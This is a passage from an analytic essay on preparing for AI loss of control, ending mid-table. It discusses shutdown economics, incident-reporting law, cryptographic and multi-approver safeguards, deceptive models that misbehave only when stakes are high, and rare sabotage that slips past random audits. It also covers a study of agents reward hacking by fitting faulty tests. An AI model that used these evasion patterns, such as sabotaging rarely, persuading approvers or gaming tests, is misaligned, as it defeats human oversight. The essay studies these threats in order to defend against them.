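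Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience, one of which keeps containment possible however capable the AI becomes. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that can't be bypassed through a computer, and restarting them could require two people on site. Monitoring the equipment used to make dangerous biological materials would remove another route to an irreversible takeover. He wants experts to list every assumption that must hold for recovery to remain possible, but it isn't clear who would manage this, and no list could be complete.

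The other kind makes a shutdown survivable. It covers supplies of food and medicine, spare power, and fuel for heating in cold countries. Gruetzemacher claims that this would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. A simple model shows when he would be right. Ignoring everything but expected costs, a shutdown is worth ordering if

p × e × L > C

Here *p* is the chance that the incident will become catastrophic if nobody shuts anything down, *e* is the chance that a shutdown would prevent this, *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, and a shutdown would cost $2 trillion and have a 50% chance of working. Leaders should then act if they think the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. If food stocks and backup power halve the cost of the shutdown, this threshold falls to 10%.

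In this example, resilience has the effect that Gruetzemacher expects. But if the shutdown has only a 5% chance of working, it is not worth ordering unless catastrophe is certain, even if it does half as much harm. This may be true of most of Vermeer's global options. Resilience to a shutdown helps most when the shutdown is likely to work, so its value depends on the first kind of resilience.

The Robot Insurgency exercise gives the claim some support. Participants worried about the social and economic effects of the emergency measures they favoured and asked for estimates, which suggests that *C* matters to people in that role. But they also had reason to hesitate because they didn't know who was attacking and doubted that a coordinated shutdown was possible. They said uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour preventive action, including disruptive action. Fear could therefore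 make leaders more willing to act even if resilience hadn't improved. No run compared a well-prepared country with a badly prepared one, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

Leaders would also have to know how resilient their country was. Gruetzemacher notes that the public cannot tell whether US plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure. If leaders overestimated the country's food reserves, they might order a shutdown that killed more people than they expected. Even justified confidence would lower their threshold for acting, which would mean more shutdowns in response to false alarms. And an American shutdown of the internet would harm many countries that had not prepared for one.

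*C* will also change. It rises as institutions come to depend on AI, so preparations that are adequate today may be inadequate in a few years.

Gruetzemacher adds that resilience could deter an AI by making a takeover harder to plan and the threat of a shutdown more credible. This argument is more speculative, and he notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon might take large risks anyway. The case for stockpiling food and protecting the grid doesn't depend on deterrence or on leaders' readiness to act, because an AI that attacked the power supply would cause the same shortages as a government that cut the power.

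### Two sets of advice on preparation

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a playbook to help governments and companies prepare for loss of control. They focus on changes that can be made before an incident. For each AI system, they ask where it is used, what it could do there and what it is authorised to do. They recommend giving every system only the permissions its task requires. A system that schedules maintenance at a power station, for instance, may need to read equipment records but not operate the equipment. They also recommend looking for ways one failure could spread to other systems and preparing emergency plans that are easy to put into action.

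Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone will eliminate misalignment, and point out that even a well-aligned system can malfunction. They expect that commercial and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more and more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which one failure could lead to loss of control. Society would then have to prevent any such failure indefinitely.

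Another RAND team, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), put more emphasis on what happens once something has gone wrong. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on warning signs, developers to practise their procedures for raising the alarm, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. They also recommend tracking computing resources, which could help to find copies of a model running in unexpected places.

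The two sets of advice cover different failures. Limits on permissions are most useful while a model is still working for somebody. They do much less against an escaped copy, which obtains its own access to machines and accounts. The RAND team's plan suits that case better but relies on early detection. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A country would want both sets of measures, and the playbook's are easier to start with because they mostly require companies to restrict systems they already run.

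Both teams want a clearer definition of loss of control, and the existing ones conflict. Stix and colleagues distinguish small deviations, "bounded" losses that people can contain at great cost, and "strict" losses that are permanent and as severe as human extinction. A future in which people survive but never regain control would be unrecoverable in Gruetzemacher's framework, but it doesn't clearly fit any of Stix and colleagues' categories. Such differences matter if two agencies have to agree that an emergency has begun.

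### Which incidents developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most specific reporting law now in force. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a website run by the Office of Emergency Services, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

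The definition of an incident is narrow. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, loss of control of a model, or the theft or escape of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

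The July intrusion therefore fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar view of the state laws in general, and adds that even a mandatory report would have to contain very little information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

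New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if no one is injured.

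SB 53 is better suited to slow learning than to emergency response. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and argues that California needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The 15-day deadline is more than twice the time between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. The 24-hour rule would be fast enough, but only if the developer knew that its model was responsible. In the exercise's first turn, 26 people were dead and nobody knew that an AI was involved. A developer whose model had copied itself elsewhere might not know either, and might have nothing to report until somebody else traced the attack to that model.

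Other defenders may learn little from the reports that do arrive. California must publish a summary of them every year, starting on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that it will be anonymised and aggregated. A water company that wanted to know how an AI system had entered another utility's network would need a faster and more detailed source.

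## Hardening infrastructure against a stronger attacker

A water company that cannot count on a timely warning has to rely on defences it built in advance. Vermeer found little that would work against a rogue AI once it had spread around the world, but he is more hopeful about barriers already in place. In a 2025 RAND report, he and Chad Heitzenrater hypothesised that people can build practical safeguards that hold against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In their summary of the work, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they argue that limits of computation, information and physics constrain every attacker, however intelligent, and that engineers can build on those limits, though they do not promise a perfect defence.

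Encryption relies on a limit of computation. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a machine that tried 10³⁰ keys a second would need more than 10³⁹ years on average to find the right one by trial and error. A power station can rely on a limit of information by sending its readings out through an optical cable that has a transmitter but no receiver at the station's end, so nothing can come back along it. A physical limit can be as simple as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the control software sends.

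### The parts of a secure system

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want AI researchers to adopt four terms from security engineering. A company that sends commands to a remote pumping station can illustrate them.

- A primitive is a basic building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as an encryption method.
- A protocol sets out how primitives work together. For example, the station might accept a command only if it carries a valid code and a serial number that the station has not seen before.
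- Practices are what people do to keep the protocol working, such as locking the keys in a safe and changing them when an employee leaves.
- A threat model describes what the attacker can do. The company might assume that an attacker can read and alter everything on the network but cannot enter the station.

A system is secure only relative to its threat model, and it can fail even if its cryptographic primitives are sound. If a technician leaves the key on an internet-connected laptop, an attacker doesn't need to try 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers several levels of AI progress, up to systems that reach or even break hard limits. He thinks an AI is more likely to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit than to break the limit itself. If he is right, most of the danger is in the protocols, practices and threat model.

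### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a story in which Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan becomes more capable at each step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add another measure each time. The last column of the table gives a condition that each measure depends on.

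| Measure | What it protects against | What must still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the keys offline | Theft over the network | Nobody carries the keys or malicious software across the gap |
| Put the equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Eavesdropping on signals that electronics give off | Too little leaks out for AIvan to use |
| Switch to post-quantum encryption | Known attacks by quantum computers | The mathematical problems behind it really are hard |
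| Use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message | Unlimited computing power | The key is truly random, stays secret and encrypts only one message |

These conditions are hard to meet. A Faraday cage leaks information, according to *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (2018), although it seems to make the information harder to intercept. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet, rests on the unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are much easier to do than to undo. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that a large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption in use. Post-quantum methods are meant to resist that attack, but they rest on another unproven assumption.

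The one-time pad needs no such assumption. Suppose the message *m* is a string of *n* bits and the key *k* is a random string of the same length. Alice sends *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. For any *c* that AIvan intercepts and any message *m* of that length, exactly one key would have turned *m* into *c*. All 2ⁿ keys are equally likely, so

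P(c | m) = 2⁻ⁿ

for every possible message. The intercepted text therefore gives AIvan no information about which message of that length Alice sent, and more computing power cannot help.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are met. A contributor to *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum discussion about confining a superintelligence, recalls that one-time pads failed in the Second World War despite the proof. In the best-known case, Soviet agencies used some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages.

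Infrastructure needs authentication as well as secrecy. AIvan could alter an encrypted command without being able to read it, because flipping a bit of *c* flips the same bit of the message that Bob recovers. The operator of a pumping station mainly needs to know that a command is genuine. Authentication codes can show this, and against some of them even a forger with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. But no code can stop AIvan from cutting the line, or from sending an order with a valid code from a control-room computer it has taken over.

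Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that AIvan may still win. They claim that each layer of protection makes AIvan use more time, computing or energy, and gives the defenders more chances to notice the attack. This is a sensible aim, but it requires some idea of the attacker's resources. A safeguard that costs $50 million to defeat keeps out a criminal gang with $10 million. Nobody knows what budget a superintelligence would have, and it might also find a cheaper way in.

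Defenders face limits too. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and always predicting whether an AI would cause harm is at least as hard. This rules out a perfect automatic test for harmful AI behaviour, but a relief valve works without predicting anything. Defenders can also reject every command they cannot show to be safe, if they are willing to reject many harmless ones.

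### When three people must approve

AIvan may find it easier to persuade a person than to break a code. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels, which are routes around a protocol's defences. They expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk discovery, and they suggest making it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or dividing a secret among them.

A divided secret can have a guarantee as strong as the one-time pad's. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the point where a random curve crosses the vertical axis. With three key-holders, the curve is a parabola and each person gets one point on it. Three points determine the parabola and so reveal the secret. Two points are compatible with every possible secret, so an attacker who fools two of the three learns nothing. (The real scheme does this with a finite set of numbers.)

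Suppose three people must approve any remote command to open a dam's gates, and an AI can persuade each of them with probability 0.1. If their decisions are independent, all three agree with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 chance of persuading each approver, which nobody has measured for a superintelligence. When Yudkowsky played a confined AI in informal experiments more than a decade ago, he often persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him. If each approver is persuaded half the time, all three agree one time in eight, and it takes ten approvers to bring the chance back down to about one in 1,000.

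The approvers' independence matters just as much. If all three ask the same AI system for advice and always follow it, the attacker only has to persuade that system. If it succeeds one time in ten, the chance of approval is 10%, a hundred times higher than before, and having three approvers instead of one adds no protection. Even if the shared adviser caused only half of each person's mistakes, the chance would still be about 5%. This is a common-cause failure, and it gets worse if the adviser is the misaligned model, because then the attacker may not have to persuade anyone.

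An attacker that can keep trying will eventually succeed even against independent approvers. At one success in 1,000, it has an even chance after about 693 attempts. A refusal should therefore do more than block one request. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt wins every approval, and *r* the chance that a refusal raises an alarm that stops the attacker for good. An attempt can end in success or in a stop, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that it ever succeeds is

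P = s / (s + (1 − s)r)

| Chance that a refusal stops the attacker | Three independent approvers | Three who follow the same adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 53% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 92% |
| 0% | certain eventually | certain eventually |

With independent approvers, the total risk stays at about 1% even if the alarm works only one time in ten. When the approvers share an adviser, the risk is 10% even with a perfect alarm, because nobody refuses when the adviser is wrong. The real figures would be worse if the attacker learned from each refusal.

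Approvers' honest mistakes limit how widely this protection can be used. If each approver wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, about 6% of them set off the alarm. A system with 1,000 legitimate requests a year would have about 59 false alarms, and staff might begin to treat alarms as routine. With ten requests a year, there would be a false alarm about every 20 months. Chains of approvers therefore suit rare and dangerous commands much better than everyday work.

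### What past failures and new science prove

Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers from AI. He replied to the RAND report in November 2025 with *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Otto. He considers the proposals on human persuasion the report's stronger part, and would like longer chains of people to guard weapons and vital infrastructure. He also values hardening because, if it worked, it would protect against hostile states and criminals with downloaded models as well as misaligned models, an advantage that alignment lacks.

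His main objection is that several of the safeguards in the report have already failed against people. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged machines at an Iranian uranium plant that had no connection to the internet. A person can be tricked into defeating a Faraday cage or giving away a key. Bandwidth limits may not help much either, because a command to open a valve may be only a few dozen bytes.

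This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that safeguards already in use might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. It is much weaker evidence against the version that Vermeer and Heitzenrater emphasise in their summary, that safeguards "deny, delay, and expose" an attack. Stuxnet was a sophisticated operation, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, but the air gap made it expensive and slow, and researchers eventually found it. However, they found it only after it had done damage, so safeguards that merely delay and expose an attack are adequate only where the harm can be repaired.

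Barten also doubts that anyone could protect enough targets, since power stations, food and water supplies, self-driving cars and weapons could all be turned against people. Lohn, who does not argue against RAND, similarly observes that US critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors and is too varied and numerous for anyone to defend all of it well. If 1,000 sites each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the expected number of break-ins is ten, and the chance of none is about 0.004%.

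This objection defeats the claim that hardening can protect a whole country, but not the claim that it can protect particular sites. Ten break-ins at water companies with spare pumps and manual controls would cause brief disruption, while one at a laboratory that holds a dangerous virus could be catastrophic. It makes sense to reserve the most expensive safeguards for places where a single failure would be irreversible, and to make the others easy to repair. Barten describes a scenario that tests this approach, in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. Repair would do little to prevent that, so defenders would have to identify and protect every system capable of killing on that scale.

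The hardest objection to answer is that an AI might use new science to invent a weapon as unexpected as the atomic bomb once was, and cryptography would be no defence. This possibility rules out any promise of security against every possible superintelligence. The more modest hypothesis could still hold, because an AI with a new theory would still need equipment, materials and time to build the weapon. Physical safeguards could slow it at that stage, as long as it did not already control factories.

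Barten's remaining objection is that engineers have to test security repeatedly as threats change, which could take years. If AI progress is fast, the safeguards may be out of date before they are finished. He therefore thinks the RAND proposal relies on slow AI progress, and he is largely right.

### How much warning defenders get

The adaptation buffer, the delay before a frontier ability becomes widely available, is one way to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. Toner bases it on a distinction between policies that target the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given moment, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. She compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed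 less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Defenders preparing for people who misuse AI can use the falling cost of AI to estimate how long they have. Toner suggests using that time to train infrastructure companies, put the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery. To gain more time, she suggests that developers delay the open release of the most capable models and that researchers get better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming.

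The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models suggests that the buffer for hacking is now around six months. A utility that needs 18 months to replace its old control equipment would therefore have to start a year before the new ability appears at the frontier. With a two-year buffer, it could wait for the ability to appear and still finish six months early.

When the newest model is the threat, defenders lose even those six months. The danger can begin inside the developer's computers, before the public knows the model exists. The July intrusion involved an unreleased research model, so Hugging Face had effectively no warning time. Delaying a model's release does not help if the model escapes during training or testing.

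Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument and is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people. Defenders could still use forecasts to prepare, and most of what they built against human attackers would remain useful. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containing a loss of control, but warn that they may be insufficient. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

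### What the attacks of 2026 show

Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, warned in November 2026 of a rise in cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He expected many more incidents because AI can find and exploit flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long. Defenders were also finding flaws faster. Large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month.

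Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack without them. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

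This is strong evidence that ordinary defences work against people using older AI, but weaker evidence about a frontier model with its own aims. The agency could count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and criminals' attacks with cheap tools tend to be easy to detect. The finding also describes what would have happened if the victims had followed advice that organisations have neglected for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) partly blames "tech on the cheap" and forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

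By 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest practice network that the AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute had not planted a flaw in the network, so the models had to find their own way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that frontier AI has changed the risks they face. A practice network has no security staff defending it, so the result does not prove that the models could defeat a well-run power company's defences, but it does suggest that correcting familiar mistakes will protect organisations less and less.

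### The cost of patching in a hurry

Hurried patching can itself cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a cluster of failures in mid-November that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies found no sign that a cyberattack had caused the failures or that they were connected. But organisations were racing to fix flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

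When attacks become more likely, a company can reasonably accept more outages in order to patch sooner. Suppose that a patch installed without testing has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage that costs $2 million, and that a week of testing lowers this to 0.1%. The testing saves $8,000 on average. If there is a 0.02% chance that someone exploits the flaw during that week, and an attack would cost $20 million, the delay costs $4,000 on average and the company should test first. If AI makes the attack five times as likely, the delay costs $20,000 on average, so the company should patch immediately and accept the higher risk of an outage.

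The advice to connect fewer systems to the internet is valuable because it gives owners more time to test patches before installing them. A machine that outsiders can't reach is less likely to be attacked in the meantime. Installing patches gradually also helps. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If the company had sent the update to a few thousand machines first, it could have found the fault while far fewer were affected.

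### Early access and money for defenders

Developers can help defenders by letting them use a new model before everyone else. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. This deliberately creates a small adaptation buffer. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* takes an optimistic view of the wider approach and predicts that powerful AI will help defenders in many ways besides repairing software.

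Early access is useful against human attackers, but only for defenders with the staff to act on what the model finds. Against a misaligned model, the value of early access depends on which model the defenders use. A misaligned model could report most of the flaws it finds and withhold a few to exploit later. Defenders could check its work with an older model or a different kind of tool, but these might miss the flaws it withheld.

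Money is the other constraint, especially for hospitals and small utilities. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that this money is for both AI resilience and medical research, to be spent over the years ahead, but he does not say how it will be divided. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, therefore overstates the commitment to societal resilience by counting the whole amount. The Foundation says it will spend at least $1 billion over the next year on medicine, jobs, resilience and community programmes together, including the first part of the $25 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the $1 billion in March as a further pledge.

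The resilience programme was finalising a little over $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote. It covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Work on model safety is partly an upstream safeguard, so not all of the "resilience" money goes to defences outside the model. Woollaston asked more than 50 experts what AI resilience means and found no agreement, which will make it hard to judge what the spending achieves.

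Zaremba expects much of the cyber funding to go to organisations that cannot easily pay for their own defences. The British evidence supports this choice, because basic repairs would have stopped most of the attacks seen this autumn. But dividing the full $130 million among only 1,000 hospitals and utilities would give each $130,000, roughly enough to employ one security engineer for a year. Zaremba also wants to prepare for new security problems from artificial general intelligence, but gives no separate budget for that work.

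## A deceptive model in wide use

A misaligned model could pass its tests, be adopted by thousands of organisations, and do harm only rarely or only under certain conditions. Hardening keeps attackers away from important systems, but these organisations would have given the model access to their accounts, code and records, so it wouldn't need to steal passwords. They would also pay for its computing, so it would leave none of the financial traces that could give away an escaped copy.

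### How systems earn trust

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a misaligned model would accomplish much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the primary defence against misalignment is downstream of the model, in the same protections that work against criminals who use AI. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People decide how much access and authority a system gets, so they think society can have very capable systems without giving them much power.

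Their main reason for confidence is the way organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system with that fault would never reach a position where it could do serious damage, because it would first have to prove itself in less critical work. Self-driving cars developed roughly this way. Over more than two decades, companies let them drive in harder conditions as the technology improved. One company, Cruise, fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

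Institutions also check consequential decisions, whoever makes them. A company may require a second signature on a large payment, and a regulator may demand evidence before a hospital uses a new device. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, permissions limited to what each task requires, and designs that make actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every AI action, because they think the person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a competitor with a less safe system.

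One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples shows how the process can fail. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which nobody would know when making a real prediction. They use the example to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly, but it also shows that a flawed system can pass its tests and reach patients even when no deception is involved.

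### Good behaviour until the stakes are high

A trial in low-stakes work can only expose a model that misbehaves when the stakes are low. A deceptive model might behave well until it had enough access to achieve something by misbehaving, and people would give it that access because of its clean record.

Suppose that of 1,000 models, 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned. Ninety of the misaligned models are crude and misbehave in one task in 1,000, whatever the stakes. The other ten are deceptive and misbehave only when the stakes are high. Each model performs 10,000 low-stakes tasks, and its owner discards it if it ever misbehaves. A crude model has about a 0.005% chance of surviving, so the trial almost certainly removes all 90. All ten deceptive models survive, along with the 900 aligned ones. A buyer's risk of choosing a misaligned model falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but the risk of choosing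 a deceptive one rises slightly, from 1% to about 1.1%, and a longer trial would not reduce it.

Kapoor and Narayanan anticipate the objection. They accept that leading models already show some deception, but reject the idea that it is an undetectable time bomb. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before release and throughout a model's use. They point out that developers already test for deception, and that progress in AI improves detection as well as deception. Defenders can also examine a model's internals, which a bank cannot do with a dishonest clerk. If detection fails, the defences outside the model remain.

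Being able to look inside a model helps, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that people can make progress on the problem. But engineers learn mostly from visible failures, such as a crack in a bridge, and successful deception leaves none. Researchers can practise detecting deception on models they have trained to deceive, but nobody can be sure that these resemble a model that became deceptive by itself.

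The AI Futures Project thinks control is useful mainly in the early stages of advanced AI, while systems are close to human ability. Its reply contrasts espionage with ordinary cybersecurity, which assumes that you know who is on your side. Nobody worries that a spam filter is secretly working against them, but an intelligence agency has to consider whether some of its own employees are working for the other side, however good its network security is.

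The comparison with a spy inside an intelligence agency suits a widely adopted model, because the model may be running defenses such as spam filters. The comparison is partly encouraging, since agencies limit what any one spy can learn by giving employees only the files they need. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years before his arrest in 1994, and he passed two lie-detector tests in that time.

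The AI Futures Project also disputes that institutions control adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed hospitals and law firms. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the doctor still makes the clinical decision, which is true, but their argument also depends on someone deciding when a system has earned more trust. If doctors come to rely on a model by habit, nobody makes that decision, and the hospital may not know there is anything to audit.

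### A flaw the public caught

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days the public noticed that the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained widely that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

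OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, with mostly good results. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

The user trial may have had the same weakness as the training, because asking users what they liked was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had also made other changes that each looked beneficial on their own. Its early assessment was that all these changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

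OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block a release. Kapoor and Narayanan were therefore right that testing for deception was already standard, but testing is a weak safeguard if the results can't stop a release. OpenAI has since committed to treating deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to hold back a model, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

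The public's success depended on the flaw appearing in ordinary conversations, where the people affected could see it. It also arrived suddenly, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, and they could post examples for others to recognise. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and had a better version ready, so it could correct the problem for everyone in about a day. A model that quietly sabotaged one answer in 10,000 would give users little to compare. If the earlier versions had the same hidden aim, going back to one of them would not help either.

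### What random audits catch

People might still find hidden sabotage by auditing a sample of the model's work. The chance of catching at least one sabotaged output is

P = 1 − (1 − saq)ᴺ

Here *s* is the share of outputs that the model sabotages, *a* is the share that people audit, *q* is the chance that an audit spots sabotage, and *N* is the number of outputs. Suppose the model sabotages one output in 10,000, people audit 1% of outputs at random, and an audit spots sabotage half the time.

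| What the model does | Sabotaged outputs | Average number of catches | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 1 million outputs | about 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Produces 10 million outputs | about 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Commits one decisive act | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Wide use makes repeated sabotage easier to discover, because a model with millions of users produces ten million outputs quickly. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan. But auditing doesn't protect against a model that waits for one opportunity, and it finds even routine sabotage slowly. Each sabotaged output has only a 0.5% chance of discovery, so on average the model sabotages about 200 before auditors find one. Two hundred wrong invoices may be tolerable, but 200 weaknesses in hospital software are not.

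Auditors who find a sabotaged output may also fail to recognise it as sabotage. Suppose that 1% of the model's outputs contain honest mistakes, which audits also spot half the time. In a million outputs, auditors would find about 50 honest mistakes and, on average, half a case of sabotage. If they did find a sabotaged output, they would probably correct it, record it as a mistake and not investigate further.

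Spreading the outputs across many customers makes the pattern harder to see. If 1,000 organisations each receive 10,000 outputs, about five of the ten million will be caught, probably at five different organisations. Each will see one odd fault in a product that generally works well. Only somebody who collected reports from all of them could tell that the faults had something in common. The developer may be best placed to collect these reports, but an outside body could do it too if customers reported to it.

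Organisations can improve these odds by choosing which outputs to audit. Suppose one output in 1,000 is high-stakes, such as a change to a dam's control software. An organisation could audit every high-stakes output and use the rest of the same budget to audit about 0.9% of the others. The chance of catching one decisive act would rise from 0.5% to 50%, while the chance of catching routine sabotage in a million outputs would fall only from 39% to 36%. The audit must happen before anyone acts on the output, and the organisation must know which outputs are high-stakes, even though a change that looks minor could turn out to be decisive.

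The quality of the audits matters as much as their number, and it may be getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If audits spotted sabotage 10% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of catching any sabotage in ten million outputs would fall from 99% to 63%.

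### Cheating that spreads between copies

The audit formula treats each output as a separate draw, but AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one of these agents cheats. The study had 17 preregistered experiments (their plans were fixed in advance) and used about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. About 80% of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

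Each agent received a programming problem whose tests included one wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

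The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
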